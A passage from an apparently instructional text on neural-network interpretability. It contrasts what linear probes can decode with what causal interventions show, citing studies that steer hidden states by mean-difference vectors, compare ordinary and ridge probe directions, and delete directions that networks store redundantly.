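A selective probe shows that the embeddings contain the category, but the network may not use that information. Huang and Chang (2025) demonstrated this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a vision transformer trained to count one to ten objects. They copied the hidden state of an image patch from the network's run on a picture with two objects into the same position in its run on a picture with one, then let the second run finish. If the answer changed from one to two, that hidden state influenced the output.

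In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from a patch containing an object, but copying the patch's hidden state had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet copying the state did change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that by the final layers, the network had already transferred the count to a separate hidden state that it uses for the answer.

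The emotion probes also scored higher than the models' own answers, but the comparison is unfair. The probes were trained on about 25,000 labelled comments and could learn how these annotators used each word, while the models had only the prompt. The higher scores therefore don't by themselves show that the models had information they didn't use.

### Moving an embedding from one category towards another

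An investigator can test whether a network uses a category by changing the embeddings and measuring the output. Let m_A and m_B be the average embeddings of categories A and B. For an item of category A with embedding h, the investigator replaces h with

h′ = h + α(m_B − m_A)

and lets the network continue from there. The number α sets the strength of the change, and α = 1 moves the item by the full distance between the averages. In the example with eight comments, the step from fear to joy is (12, 0), so the comment at (−7, 1) moves to (5, 1), exactly where one of the joy comments is.

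If the network uses the category, its output should become more typical of B. A shift of the same length in a random direction is an essential control, because any large disturbance can change the output. The investigator should also check that the output still makes sense.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) applied this method to 32 languages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It computed the average hidden state for each language, then shifted hidden states from the language of a question towards another language. It used 70 questions in every language and scored the answers on both the share in the target language and their relevance to the question. The combined score, out of 100, averaged 84.5 across the target languages, compared with 67.7 when the prompt instead asked, in English, for an answer in the target language. Shifting the hidden states worked poorly for a few languages, such as Tibetan (8.5) and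 Maltese (15.6). These scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer and strength for each method.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) shifted the hidden states of Qwen 3.5-2B along the principal component that best separated English from Chinese. At layer 18, a shift of five times the average distance between the languages made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese. Random shifts of the same length, used as a control, made only 2.7% Chinese, so the effect depends on the direction of the shift. But a shift this large can take hidden states outside their normal range, so the result is better evidence that the direction can control the output than that the network normally relies on it that much.

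### Why a failed intervention may not mean much

If the output doesn't change, the investigator may have chosen the wrong direction. *CLaS-Bench* also reports results for probes that identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. Yet moving the hidden states along the probes' weight vectors scored only 48.6, compared with 84.5 for moving them along the difference between averages.

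Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how an accurate probe can point in a useless direction. For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the weight on each principal component is

w = (covariance with the target) / (variance of the component).

A component that hardly varies can receive a huge weight from a tiny covariance, even if the network never uses it. Ridge regression limits such weights by adding a positive constant to the variance in the denominator.

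Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of 8,000 people. For pairs of people, they replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with the other's, then measured the squared error in the decade the model predicted, taking the second person's decade as correct. The error was 13.7 with the ordinary probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with ridge regression. The ordinary probe fitted its training data more closely, but the ridge probe predicted the birth years of new people better. In a small transformer they also tested, the ordinary probe was more accurate even on new data, yet moving the hidden states along its directions had almost no effect. They chose the strength of the ridge penalty based on the intervention's effect, so some of the improvement reflects that choice.

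Deleting a direction can also mislead when the network stores the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a network that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). Deleting the first coordinate disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read y from the second. The network may also be able to use the second coordinate, so its output may depend on y even if the deletion doesn't change it.

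In Jiang's experiments, probes refitted after the deletion regained their original accuracy. Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe could recover the information. This lowered two pretrained models' relative accuracy on the task by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 3%. An investigator who deletes a category from the embeddings should therefore train a new probe to confirm that the category is gone.

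Some evidence suggests that language models use emotional categories. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moving hidden states along a line between joy and anger changed the tone of the output in the intended direction. Three raters who did not know which shift had produced each text all agreed. The text stayed fluent when shifted towards joy but became incoherent and full of garbled profanity when shifted towards anger, so part of the effect of the anger shift may be damage to the model.

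Joy and anger also differ in being positive or negative, the division that already dominated the clusters in Iyer and colleagues' study. A stricter test would move embeddings from the average for fear to the average for nervousness and check whether the model's answers change accordingly.
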